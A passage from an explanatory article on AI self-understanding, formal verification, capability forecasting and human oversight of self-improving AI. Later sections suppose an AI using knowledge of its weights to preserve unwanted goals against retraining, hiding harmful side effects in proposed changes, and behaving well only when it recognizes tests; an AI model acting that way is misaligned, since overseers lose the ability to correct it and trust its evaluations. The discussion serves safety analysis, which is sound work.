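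An AI that gives advice to millions of people is an even harder case. A model that included everything they might do with the advice would include terrible outcomes for almost any answer, so the verifier would have to reject nearly every answer. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself be a general intelligence.

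### From guarantees to secure software

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on these ideas through a £59 million programme, which Dalrymple directed at first. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through such a verifier, or "gatekeeper".

The programme has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he no longer wanted to fund specialized AI for writing proofs, because he expected general models to learn this soon anyway. The agency put the £18 million into tools instead. It later dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems in favour of cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become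 openly available. In the programme's revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

Software security is a promising field for proofs because its specifications can be precise. In an earlier American project, formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, ran on real machines, one of them a crewed helicopter, and withstood sustained attacks by experts. The main obstacle was that larger systems needed disproportionately more human work, but AI could now do that work. Ammann points out that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people will have to examine those most carefully.

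Results for AI agents are modest so far. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that monitoring an agent while it works is the only approach shown to be in commercial use, and that it gives guarantees only one or a few steps ahead. In one experiment, blocking most individually unsafe actions didn't reliably lead agents to finish their tasks safely. No method in the survey combined correctness, completeness, scale, a sound link to real meanings and continued usefulness.

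Another approach is to replace parts of a network with readable code, as Michaud and colleagues did for small networks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this as a research priority and notes that it would reduce what the AI can do. A physicist can write a program for a rocket-steering method they discovered, but can't write one for how they recognize their mother.

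### Predicting abilities from trends

People may be able to predict an AI's abilities without understanding it at all, because opaque systems have improved along measurable trends. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of language models, their error in predicting text, falls steadily as training uses more computation, C:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about 11%. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth as much computation.

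However, loss is a poor guide to particular abilities. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems, but other abilities were harder to predict. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones at judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, but GPT-4 reversed that trend.

Smooth progress can also look sudden to someone who measures only finished tasks. If a task has ten independent steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task in 0.1% of attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. A forecaster who tracked the individual steps would have predicted the rise, but only if they knew in advance which steps mattered.

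A combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of this. Epoch AI, which compiles the index, estimates that the leading score has grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. But it found that the score had grown about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have underestimated later scores. Even experts who follow the measurements have underestimated progress. Dalrymple said in November 2025 that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected, and that METR's measurements confirmed this.

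Self-understanding could make the overall trend less regular. Trial and error tends to produce many small gains that average out to a steady trend, while analysis might reveal one large flaw and how to fix it. If the efficiency of AI software normally triples each year, a single insight that improved it tenfold would bring about two years of progress at once. Progress in opaque systems can also speed up unexpectedly, as it did in 2024, but a particular insight couldn't be predicted from any of the trends.

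Understanding a model is much better than extrapolating a trend for predicting a specific success or failure. Gao and colleagues knew that their model averaged its signal for open brackets, so they could predict that it would fail on long nested lists. They couldn't have predicted this from a scaling law. An AI that understood its own design might know before training that a change would improve its arithmetic without affecting its Spanish. It still couldn't predict everything a smarter successor would think of.

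Self-understanding would help least with predicting when improvements will happen. Once engineers have a design, they can estimate the training time from the design's size and the number of chips, whether or not they can understand the trained network. If the design still depends on a discovery, the AI would have to predict when it will have an idea it hasn't had yet.

### Who holds the understanding?

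Suppose an AI tells its engineers that changing 200 of its weights will make it better at mathematics. They make the change in a copy, and its mathematics improves. They still don't know whether the change also made the copy less willing to accept correction. If the AI understands its weights and the engineers don't, the engineers can only test how the copy behaves, and the AI knows more than they do about what to test for.

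An AI with unwanted goals could also use its self-understanding to preserve them. An AI that can't read its weights has much the same problem as its makers, because neither knows how to ensure that a successor will have the goals they intend. If the AI learned how its weights encode its goals, it could copy those goals into the successor and perhaps protect them from later training. People would welcome this added stability in an AI whose goals they approved of.

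Writers on recursive self-improvement have long worried that a system might not keep its values as its abilities grow. The online magazine Foom reported on a dispute about this before an April 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement, where the organizers expected more than 500 people. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said it was unconscionable that such research was happening, and complained that researchers were treating it like an arcane mathematical problem. Mingchen Zhuge, one of the organizers, agreed that they could make the emphasis on safety clearer, but said the field was still at an early stage and they wanted to encourage a broad range of methods.

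If people share the AI's understanding of itself, they can check each change before it takes effect. They could test the AI's explanation of the change on a copy of the AI, along with their own predictions about tasks that seem unrelated. To hide a side effect, the AI would need an explanation that passed all these tests.

People may not have time to examine every change a fast-improving AI proposes. Suppose it proposes 1,000 changes a day and people can examine only 50, chosen at random. If 2% of the changes have a harmful side effect, and reviewers always spot it in the changes they examine, they have about a 64% chance of catching at least one that day. If only one of the 1,000 is harmful, the chance falls to 5%. Ammann hopes that better tools will let a small team oversee a much larger group of AI agents by directing people's attention to the decisions that need it.

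Meanwhile, the reasoning that some models write out as they work has become harder for people to read.

### Checking the product instead of the producer

People can verify a mathematical proof written by an AI without understanding or trusting the AI. In a language such as Lean, every step has to follow from fixed rules, and a small, well-studied program checks each one. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to a needle in a haystack, hard to find but easy to recognize. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs checked this way, and other AI systems have since written machine-checked proofs of research results. People still need to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant.

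The same method works for software with an exact specification. An AI could design a faster sorting routine for itself and attach a proof that it always returns the same list as the old one. ARIA expects such proofs to be much harder to cheat on than tests, since a program can pass tests by handling only the tested cases, while a proof has to cover every case. Much self-improvement could be safe in this sense even if the AI proposing it were opaque or untrustworthy.

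Checking a successor's goals is different from checking a finished product like a proof, because the successor will keep producing plans and answers in situations that nobody has listed. People could run each plan or answer through a verifier, but this would require a world model and a specification, which guaranteed safe AI still lacks for most of what a general intelligence does. They also can't ask for a proof that the network has the goals they intended, because no one knows how to express such goals in terms of weights.

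The remaining option is to test the successor's behaviour. An AI that recognized the tests could behave well only during them, and Dalrymple and colleagues say this possibility makes it hard for any such evaluation to rule out deception. Tests can also miss differences when there is no deception. The counting and comparing networks for exclusive or seem identical on the four standard input cases, but differ when both inputs are one half. Someone who had read their weights would know to try that input, but a tester without access to the weights might only ever check the four standard cases.
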